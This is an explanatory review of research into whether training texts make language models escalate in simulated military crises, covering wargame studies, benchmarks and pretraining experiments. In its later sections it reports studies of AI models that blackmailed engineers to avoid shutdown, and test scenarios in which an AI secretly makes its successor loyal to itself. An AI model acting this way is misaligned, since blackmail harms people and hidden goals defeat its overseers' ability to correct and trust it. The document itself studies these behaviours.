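# Do training texts make language models escalate? Testing the claim with targeted fine-tuning and training-data attribution

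## The claim that models learned escalation from their training texts

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, several research groups have had them play governments in simulated international crises. The models have often escalated, moving up a scale that runs from peaceful acts through posturing and non-violent pressure to violence and nuclear use. Some of these researchers suspect that the models learned this from human writing about deterrence and war. The corpus hypothesis is the claim that models escalate because their training texts (their corpus) treat escalation more fully than restraint. Changing those texts, for example by adding new writing on peacemaking, should change the behaviour if the hypothesis is right but will do little if it is wrong.

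### How a language model is made

For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a short word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a formula with billions of adjustable numbers.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, sets those numbers. Developers run an enormous corpus through the program, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far). One open corpus, Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), holds 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion web documents.

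This might lead models to escalate. Suppose that seven in ten passages about a naval blockade go on to describe a counter-threat and three go on to describe talks. A model that predicts such text well will give the counter-threat a probability of about 70 per cent, whether the writers were recommending it, reporting it or deploring it. How often escalation follows in contexts like the one the model is facing would therefore matter more than the total amount of writing on war.

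Pretraining yields a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice. In their 2024 Foreign Affairs essay *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, Stanford researchers Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider explain that even a military model needs recipes and romance novels in its corpus, because vetted text alone would not be enough. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers. Human raters also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. This use of ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, and outside researchers can do it too. Lamparth and Schneider warn that developers have little control over which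 underlying rule a model learns from the rated examples. A model trained to prefer harmless answers in everyday chats may or may not apply that preference in a game about blockades.

### What a crisis simulation is

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation that much of the later work cites. Eight copies of one model each govern an invented nation with a short history and its own goals, which for some nations include overturning the existing order. The game lasts 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, each copy receives the state of the world and a list of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements through cyberattacks to a full nuclear attack. It writes its private reasoning in under 250 words and chooses up to three actions, plus any number of messages. A separate model then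 summarises the consequences, which go into the next day's prompt.

To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six classes and scored class x at 2^x − 4, without showing the models the scores. De-escalation scores −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a quite different design, in which two models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. They move at the same time, and each can announce one action and take another. The corpus hypothesis concerns an escalatory disposition, meaning a stable tendency to choose escalation across many scenarios, prompts and repeated runs, which one nuclear strike in one run does not establish.

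### From a guess to an argument

Most of the models that Rivera and colleagues tested seldom de-escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, whereas human players in comparable games tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues guessed that the models may have picked up this tendency from scholarship on international relations, which is mostly about how nations escalate and was probably in the models' training data. They added that this idea "needs to be tested in future experiments".

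Lamparth, a co-author of that study, put the point more firmly in Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (July 2024), judging that the models "most likely" replicate biases in their training data. Lamparth attributed these biases to academic works, more of which deal with escalation and deterrence than with de-escalation, and to game-like texts such as text-based role-playing games. The games would work differently from the academic works. In a role-playing game something has to happen on every turn, and a crisis simulation with turns, a menu and an opponent looks more like a game transcript than a treatise on deterrence. Lamparth offered no measurement for either source.

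Schneider, another co-author, suggested why the scholarship might lean this way. "Non-events are harder to study than events," Schneider told Michael Hirsh of Politico in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). An avoided war leaves much less to explain than one that breaks out. Schneider named the Cuban Missile Crisis as one of the few exceptions. The technology site The Decoder reversed this in its summary of the interview, listing the crisis among the peaceful outcomes that rarely get detailed coverage. Schneider also told Hirsh, of the models' behaviour, "We don't really know why that is."

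Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give the fullest version of the argument. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie specializes in wargaming at Berkeley. They point out that models train only on the strategic thought available as text, which they describe as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies, deterrence theory, and the instrumental logic of nuclear signaling". Classic nuclear strategists such as Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn, Bernard Brodie and Robert Jervis wrote about threat, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames also tend to start from situations in which leaders are already weighing nuclear use.

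Panda and Reddie think official doctrine makes matters worse. Deterrence works only if the adversary believes the threat, so governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials and experts question the credibility of those threats in private, and little of that talk reaches a training corpus. Panda and Reddie also say that few people have written about steering an intense conventional war away from nuclear use, ending a nuclear war after limited use, or tolerating defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. They urge their colleagues to write more on these subjects, partly for language models to read.

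The claim combines two complaints about the training texts. The first is that writing on restraint is scarce, which more writing could fix. The second is that public doctrine misrepresents how leaders really think, which would remain true even if the corpus had equal numbers of texts on escalation and restraint. An experiment that adds diplomatic texts to a corpus tests the first complaint but barely tests the second.

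The claim about the canon is also open to doubt, because a text about escalation need not encourage it. Jervis is known for showing how leaders who misread one another can spiral into hostility, and a model that learned this well could become more careful. Not all private deliberations are missing, either. Payne puts the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 43 hours and 260,000 words. Panda and Reddie call reasoning about how models weigh such material "fraught with uncertainty" and offer theirs as a plausible explanation.

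In a published reply, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) misquote them as writing of the "instrumental logic of nuclear war". The original phrase ends in "nuclear signaling", which means threats and displays intended to get results without a strike. The difference matters because a corpus full of signalling should produce models that threaten often and strike rarely, while a corpus full of nuclear war-fighting should produce models that strike.

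A variant of the hypothesis is that models also learn restraint from their training texts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models launch far less often when they reason in Japanese, and suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bomb is the cause. Touchent had no access to the training corpora and looked instead at Wikipedia, which is probably in all of them. The Japanese prefix *hibaku* is used for people and things that the bomb irradiated, including survivors, pianos, streetcars and trees. Touchent lists five terms from this atomic-bomb vocabulary that have their own Japanese articles and no English equivalent. This evidence at least comes from actual text, but a handful of article titles is little indication of how often Japanese authors counsel restraint.

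### Four links that all have to hold

The corpus hypothesis is really a chain of claims, and each could fail while the others stand.

| Link | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Skew | Training texts treat escalation more fully than restraint. | A count in a representative corpus finds restraint covered as often and in as much detail. |
| Acquisition | Pretraining on those texts gives the model an escalatory disposition. | Two models, pretrained alike except that one corpus has balanced texts in place of the skewed ones, escalate equally. |
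| Survival | The disposition outlasts post-training. | The two base models differ, but the difference disappears once both have had the same post-training. |
| Expression | The disposition drives the choices made in the game. | Models that differ in disposition on other tests make the same moves in the game. |

If fine-tuning a model on pacifist essays made it escalate less, that would show that texts can shift such choices. It would not show that the original corpus was skewed, or that the skew produced the original behaviour. A sedative can calm an anxious patient even though a lack of sedatives did not cause the anxiety. Comparing a base model with post-trained ones is also inconclusive. Rivera and colleagues found that their base model was the readiest to use nuclear weapons, which fits the hypothesis but also fits a model that answers erratically.

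### Nobody seems to have counted

Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth, Schneider, and Panda and Reddie all assert the skew without measuring it. They know the scholarly literature well, so their impression of it deserves some weight, but most of a pretraining corpus is other kinds of text.

No known published count compares escalatory with conciliatory texts in an open corpus. The closest evidence comes from *OBELICS* (2023), which describes an open collection of web documents that combine text and images. *OBELICS* applied a topic model, a method that groups words that tend to occur together, to 100,000 random documents. With 20 topics, "War" accounted for 4.26 per cent, behind "Music" at 5.23 and "Politics" at 6.35. That figure measures how common the subject is, not whether the texts favour escalation. The topic's defining words, which include "said", "military", "russia", "president" and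 "forces", suggest news reports.

A rough calculation supports the same point. If 4 per cent of a 24-trillion-token corpus concerned war, that would be about a trillion tokens. A hundred strategy books of 150,000 tokens each come to 15 million, which is tens of thousands of times less. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that textbooks, courses and op-eds repeat the canon's ideas, and that a prompt asking for a strategic adviser may draw on expert writing far more than its share of the corpus would suggest. The claim would then be about the text's influence rather than its quantity, and counting tokens alone could not settle it.

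It would still be useful to count the passages in which crises escalate or de-escalate, and the tools exist. Every document in *Essential-Web v1.0* has a subject code modelled on library classification. Its developers used these codes to estimate that mathematics makes up less than 0.5 per cent of Common Crawl, the web archive from which they drew the corpus. Researchers could use the same codes to find documents on international relations and military affairs. Labelling each passage by whether the crisis escalates or de-escalates, and whether the author approves, would be harder. The result would also describe only one open corpus. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight leading models on nuclear policy questions and declined to explain why the models differ, because their training data and procedures are undisclosed.

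### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is post-training. Payne suspects that RLHF gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a restraint that deadlines could overcome, although Panda and Reddie describe Payne as blaming RLHF for escalation. The other is the design of the game. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported that their models found ways out of a crisis until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective.

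The explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win may bring out a tendency that the model learned from its texts. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the explanations with so few runs. They propose a larger experiment that would measure how much the game contributes to escalation by varying the objectives and the format of the moves while keeping the model fixed. But because the training texts would also stay fixed, the experiment could not show whether any remaining escalation came from the corpus or from post-training.

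## What crisis simulations with finished models show

All of these simulations used finished models, so researchers could change the game, the prompt or the model, but not the texts the model had learned from. The games can show how strong the tendency to escalate is, how much of it depends on the setting, and which explanations fit the pattern.

### Reading an escalation score

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training. Each model played ten games from a neutral starting point, ten that started with an invasion and ten that started with a cyberattack. They scored each turn by adding up the weights of each nation's actions and averaging the totals across the eight nations.

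A turn with no attacks can have a higher average score than a turn with a nuclear strike. If one nation launches a nuclear attack (60 points) and signs two trade agreements (−2 each) while the other seven wait, the total is 56 and the average is 7. If every nation instead forms an alliance and builds up its army (both posturing, 4 points each), the average is 8.

The menu also has more escalatory actions than de-escalatory ones. Of its 27 actions, six de-escalate, two keep the status quo, seven are posturing, and twelve escalate. A random action scores about 11.9 points on average (320/27), so a player choosing three at random each turn would average about 36 points per turn, or somewhat less if it had no nuclear weapons. None of the five models averaged more than 22 over a game. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of a tendency to escalate, and anything that makes a careful model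 more erratic will tend to raise its score.

GPT-3.5's score in the neutral scenario rose by 156 per cent, from 10.15 on the first day to 26.02 on the last. Rivera and colleagues report the increase as 256 per cent, but that is the last score as a percentage of the first. The other models' scores also rose, but most of those increases were not statistically significant.

### What the base model can and cannot tell us

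These are the results for the neutral scenario, with a row added for random choice. The percentages are shares of all actions, including messages.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
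| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| Random choice | 22.2% | 14.8% | 7.4% | about 36 |

Whether GPT-3.5 or the base model is more escalatory depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 has a higher mean score, but it launched nuclear strikes about a thirtieth as often. The difference in scores is small enough that it could be due to chance. The score is also a sum, so it grows with activity. Going by the published counts, GPT-3.5 submitted about 580 actions per game and the base model about 290. Per action, the base model earned about 7.4 points and GPT-3.5 about 4. More than half of the base model's points came from nuclear strikes, while about half of GPT-3.5's came from posturing.

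The difference between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 is weak evidence that pretraining instils a habit of launching nuclear weapons and post-training removes it. GPT-4-Base launches them in 7 per cent of its actions and GPT-4 never does, but random choice would give almost exactly 7 per cent. Rivera and colleagues describe the base model's spread of actions as "much closer to even" than the others'. Its choices were not purely random, since it used violent non-nuclear actions much less often than chance would predict. Still, its private notes often contained barely any reasoning. One entry reads "blahblah blahblah blah". Another reproduces the opening text of Star Wars, after which the model started peace negotiations. It justified one full nuclear attack with the words "I just want to have peace in the world."

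Even if GPT-4-Base were perfectly coherent, comparing it with GPT-4 would not show whether pretraining texts make models escalate. The two models presumably share a pretraining corpus, so the comparison shows only the total effect of post-training, which teaches a model both to follow instructions and to be cautious. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in both pretraining and post-training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the corpus either.

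A later experiment suggests how much randomness matters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the neutral scenario with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, at different temperatures. Temperature, T, controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two options from 90 and 10 per cent to about 99 and 1 per cent.

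Over ten games per setting, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01. Nearly half of the measured escalation disappeared when the model kept to its most likely words. A doctrine absorbed from thousands of books should show up in those words, so the escalation that remained is a better candidate for a real disposition than the part that disappeared. Even at the lowest temperature, the score had climbed to 6.7 by the last day.

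### How much of the escalation comes from the game

Payne reports the most dramatic results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, choosing each turn from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw a verbal description of each option but no numbers. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for military targets. In 76 per cent, play reached the level of threatening strategic strikes on cities. Full strategic war occurred three times, twice because of a rule that occasionally replaces a chosen action with a more severe one. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) remarks on how little horror the models expressed, although the game included a reminder of what nuclear war would do.

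No model ever chose any of the eight options that involve a concession. The rules give models a reason to avoid these options. Whichever side takes the more escalatory action gains territory, broadly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. A concession therefore usually loses territory, and a player watching the territory balance could work that out. Some of the scenario texts also encourage escalation. The prompt for the first-strike scenario includes the warning that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and the claim that success requires decisive nuclear action. In a different scenario, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'".

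Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War framing primed the models, and replies that three models given the same framing behaved very differently and kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. This is a good answer to the claim that the framing explains everything. But every game used the framing, so we can't tell how much of the escalation common to all three models came from it.

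League and Dawson came closer to doing so. They simulated two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players wrote their moves in free form and, at first, set their own agendas. In the first game, they staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players resolved the crisis without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, Red was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed. League and Dawson ran each game only a few times. They note that their setup differs from Payne's in two ways, the free-form moves and the absence of assigned goals, and that they do not know which one mattered.

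Rivera and colleagues had already run something like this test in 2024, as one of several prompt variations. Their simulated nations had strong goals even in the "neutral" scenario. Orange wanted its historic borders back "by all available means, including military interventions". When they deleted the goals, GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, although its mean score hardly changed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed no significant difference, but they had chosen very few such actions even with the goals. So goals do seem to drive the worst outcomes in at least one model, while steady posturing continues without them.

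Even a goal that isn't aggressive can have this effect. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the briefing, the president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Including those priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon.

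The same experiment casts some doubt on whether there is a general escalation bias to explain. All three models were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions, and GPT-4o on 9. On the other actions, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts and sometimes less.

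League and Dawson propose a larger experiment to separate the effects of these two features. In a single scenario, models would either write their own moves or pick from a menu, and either choose their own goals or be assigned them. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough for the four conditions. If models used nuclear weapons only when the game assigned them a goal, regardless of the move format, the high rates in earlier studies would reflect the design of the games more than the models' own tendencies.

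### Post-training as an explanation for restraint

When models play under the same rules, the game can't be the reason they behave differently. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and at most announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within a 16-turn game.

Payne argues that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from RLHF: raters reward answers that seem harmless, so a model may come to value de-escalation for its own sake, even where the game punishes it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Even then, it described its strikes as limited to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war.

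The post-training hypothesis would explain the restraint but not the willingness to escalate. For the latter, Payne mentions several possible causes, including training data with "extensive Cold War strategic literature treating tactical nuclear weapons as usable", a lack of human fear, and calculation. Payne also concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the hypothesis, since a different base model might produce the same pattern. The effect of the deadlines is also uncertain because they were attached to particular scenarios, including the one about an imminent first strike and one about the regime's survival. Some of the change may be due to those scenarios rather than the deadlines.

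### Signs of learned associations

Some experiments change a single detail that shouldn't affect a model's answer unless the model has learned something about that detail. The largest is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a collaboration between the data company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It has 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation in which the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

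The models chose one of the two nuclear options between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of the time. Random choice would give 40 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model. Frequent threats and rare strikes would be expected from a model trained on a corpus full of nuclear signalling, but also from any model that rates a strike as worse than a threat.

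Jensen and colleagues put different states into otherwise identical scenarios. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate less, by at most about 8 points, and the change was significant for only three of the eight models. Since only the name differs, the gap between the countries must come from what the models learned about them in training. A model may be predicting what North Korea would do, or judging that a weaker state has more need of nuclear threats, so the gap is not necessarily a bias.

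Such associations also do not always point the same way. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, on an earlier benchmark, reports that all eight models tested recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China. It adds that differences between models "likely stem from differences in training data and fine-tuning practices". That is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark could not test it, and Scale AI acknowledges that the new one cannot either. The new benchmark is also harder to use for studying the corpus because its scenarios draw partly on scholarly work in strategic studies, the literature suspected of making models escalate. Its questions may therefore lead models to draw on that literature in a way that an ordinary request for advice would not.

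Touchent varied the language instead of the country. In this game, only one side, Alpha, has nuclear weapons, and the model makes a single choice in the last round, after nine rounds of rising pressure. Launching guarantees victory, and the other side cannot retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, the rates were 40 per cent and zero. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, four of them because they launched almost every time in any language.

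A second test separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. When the prompt was in English, launches occurred in 37 per cent of runs with an instruction to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent with an instruction to reason in English, so translation of the prompt cannot be the only cause. The result also fits the idea that nuclear weapons have different associations in Japanese training text. But French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, although it has no comparable vocabulary of atomic-bomb survival, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The result does not show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible, since both may differ between languages.

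League and Dawson mention a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. This is the clearest sign of remembered text, as the model seems to have been repeating history. A crisis between two invented countries has no history to repeat, so any effect of the training texts there would have to work through something more general, such as a habit of answering threats with threats.

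### Reducing escalation without retraining

Elbaum and Panter also tried three changes to the prompt, each under about 50 words. In the first, they added a summary of a RAND Corporation review of escalation research, with advice such as remembering that adversaries may misread one's actions. This lowered the average score by 8 per cent. In the second, they asked the model to write its private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking the other side, which lowered the score by 28 per cent, to 4.61. In the third, they asked for private thoughts about strategies for de-escalation. This lowered the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare.

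The third worked best because the model writes its thoughts before it chooses its actions, and a paragraph about calming things down makes calm actions more likely to follow.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one scenario, which is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting it to escalate more than the larger models because it had less safety training. But its escalation score before any intervention was 6.37, lower than the 9.78 GPT-4 averaged in the original study.

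Showing that a prompt can reduce escalation is weak evidence about where the escalation came from. A prompt selects among behaviours that the model can already produce. A model that had learned to escalate from Herman Kahn's writing might respond to an instruction about de-escalation just as readily as one that was only reacting to the rules of the game. Prompts can also increase escalation. In Touchent's game, telling Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent when Alpha was already winning, with the model and the rest of the prompt unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between describing their simulated players as pacifists and describing them as aggressive sociopaths, although such descriptions would be expected to matter.

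A summary of expert knowledge had little effect, while an instruction about what to think about had a large one. If the same held in training, adding informative texts on crisis management might achieve less than adding texts that show people choosing restraint. But 50 words in a prompt are a poor substitute for millions of words of training text, so only a training experiment could settle the question.

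### What a good measure of escalation needs

Such an experiment would compare models trained on different texts, so it needs to measure a lasting disposition rather than the accidents of one game. It has to ask each question more than once, because a difference between two models on a single run could easily be luck. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. According to Scale AI, the figure was 25 per cent for the least consistent model and 72 per cent for the most consistent.

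But repeating a single scenario is not enough. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. A model may escalate over blockades but not over border incidents, and running a blockade scenario a thousand times will not reveal the difference. Jensen and colleagues therefore average within each scenario first and then across scenarios, so each scenario counts equally no matter how many answers it produced. Payne's 21 games, by comparison, are spread over seven scenarios.

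Models also tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the benchmark shuffles the options on every run. It repeats some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, to check whether the list omits a response the model would choose. A fixed list makes answers easy to count, but it may also make a crisis look like a game in which something has to happen. Free-form moves avoid that, but a person or another model has to judge how escalatory each move is. Using both formats would be best. If a change in the training texts altered a model's choices from a list but not its free-form moves, it might only have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

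Along with the mean score, studies should also report separate rates for threats, conventional attacks and nuclear strikes, and compare them with the rates random choice would produce. Otherwise, a model that has merely become less coherent will look more warlike. This matters especially after retraining, which can easily damage a small model's ability to follow the game.

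## Pretraining models from scratch with texts added or removed

The most direct test of the corpus hypothesis is to pretrain two models that differ only in their training texts and compare how they act. Researchers could remove the deterrence literature from one corpus and keep everything else the same, including post-training. If one model then escalates less than the other, the cause is either the missing texts or chance.

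Pretraining results vary by chance because training starts from random numbers and takes the documents in random order. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained five small models nine times each with new random seeds and found that the runs mostly developed alike, with a few outliers. Dispositions may be less stable. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared repeated runs of an older kind of model and found that their bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.6. Post-training adds more random variation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some biases were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much higher with another, although averages over seeds were steadier.

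Several runs per corpus are therefore better than one. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each corpus gets n runs, the difference between the two corpora's average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s at 5 percentage points and three runs per corpus, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

No published study has tested for escalation by pretraining models from scratch with texts added or removed. In the closest study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave because they were trained on texts about AIs misbehaving.

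### Four models and what they read

The web is full of descriptions of AIs that lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off, from HAL 9000 to the examples in technical papers on AI safety. A model that is told it is an AI might do what those texts have led it to expect of AIs. Anthropic thinks this happened to Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

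Tice and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, the last part of pretraining, which uses better texts and some multiple-choice questions. The baseline corpus was ordinary web text, and a filtered corpus left out texts about AI. The other two corpora added synthetic documents to ordinary web text. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens and showed AIs behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

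The filter used a list of terms. It dropped any document that mentioned Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, for example, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "deceives". The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled sample that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating others. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news report about a Pentagon advisory board's public session on AI ethics and a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a networking course.

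For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For each question, other models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries, and they explained why the AI turned down the alternative. Another 1,503 held-out questions, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents and were used to test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

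### What changed, and by how much

These are the percentages of bad choices. In the last column, the post-trained model answered the questions that had matching documents, with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI texts removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
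| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Good examples after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Among the four main models, good examples had by far the largest effect, which was about as strong on the held-out questions. Bad examples added 6 points on the matched questions and nothing on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding examples of AIs behaving well works better than filtering out examples of AIs behaving badly. Doing both brought the base model down to 4 per cent, but after post-training the filter made little further difference.

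Random guessing would score 50, so the baseline's 45 is close to chance. The baseline also had the strongest bias towards one position in the list of options. Since every question appeared in both orders, that bias pulls a score towards 50. Some of the 14-point drop after filtering may therefore have occurred because the filtered model's answers depended more on the content of the options. The scores of 9 and 74 are far from chance in opposite directions, and they are the best evidence here that texts can instil a tendency.

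Only one model was pretrained on each corpus, at about $35,000 per run. The error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not across repeated training runs. Chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a 36-point gap, but it could explain a 6-point gap. The content was also not quite the only difference, because the models trained with extra documents throughout pretraining received the rest of their data in a different order.

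Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven standard ability tests from 49 per cent to 45, or to 47 when the examples came late. The largest drops were in easy science questions (85 to 74) and everyday physical reasoning (66 to 55, where guessing gives 50). The model given bad examples did just as poorly on physical reasoning, so the good behaviour in the documents is probably not what lowered the scores.

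Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these reduced bad choices far less than documents written to match the questions. The stories are mostly plot and scenery, and their situations are less like those in the test. Either difference could explain the weaker effect, but much of the main result seems to depend on a close match between documents and questions.

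### What survives post-training

All the models had the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of adding good examples in pretraining persisted, with 9 per cent bad choices against the baseline's 34 per cent. The effect of filtering persisted less, with 6 percentage points fewer bad choices than the baseline.

The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining now made fewer bad choices than the baseline, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. Models given the bad examples only at the end stayed worse than the baseline. If escalation works the same way, a model trained early on with more text about nuclear threats could make fewer threats once it became an assistant, and a comparison of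 finished models would give the wrong direction for the text's effect.

Timing mattered less for good examples, since adding them after midtraining took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and gave the same 9 per cent. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered a great deal. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, in which an assistant with good values reflects on what it has just read in the light of a written constitution. One model was trained on the comments throughout and another only in midtraining, and both then had identical post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, the model given comments throughout chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model given them only in midtraining, which did no better than a model trained without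 them.

That result came from a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model's lead was about 4 points. A small experiment on escalation could therefore show no effect even if a larger one would show a clear effect. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same style as the comments, and it mostly did not appear when the same prompts had ordinary answers.

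The subject of post-training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic texts. The model scored 32 points higher on English questions about animals after post-training on coding than after post-training on general helpfulness, which most assistants get plenty of.

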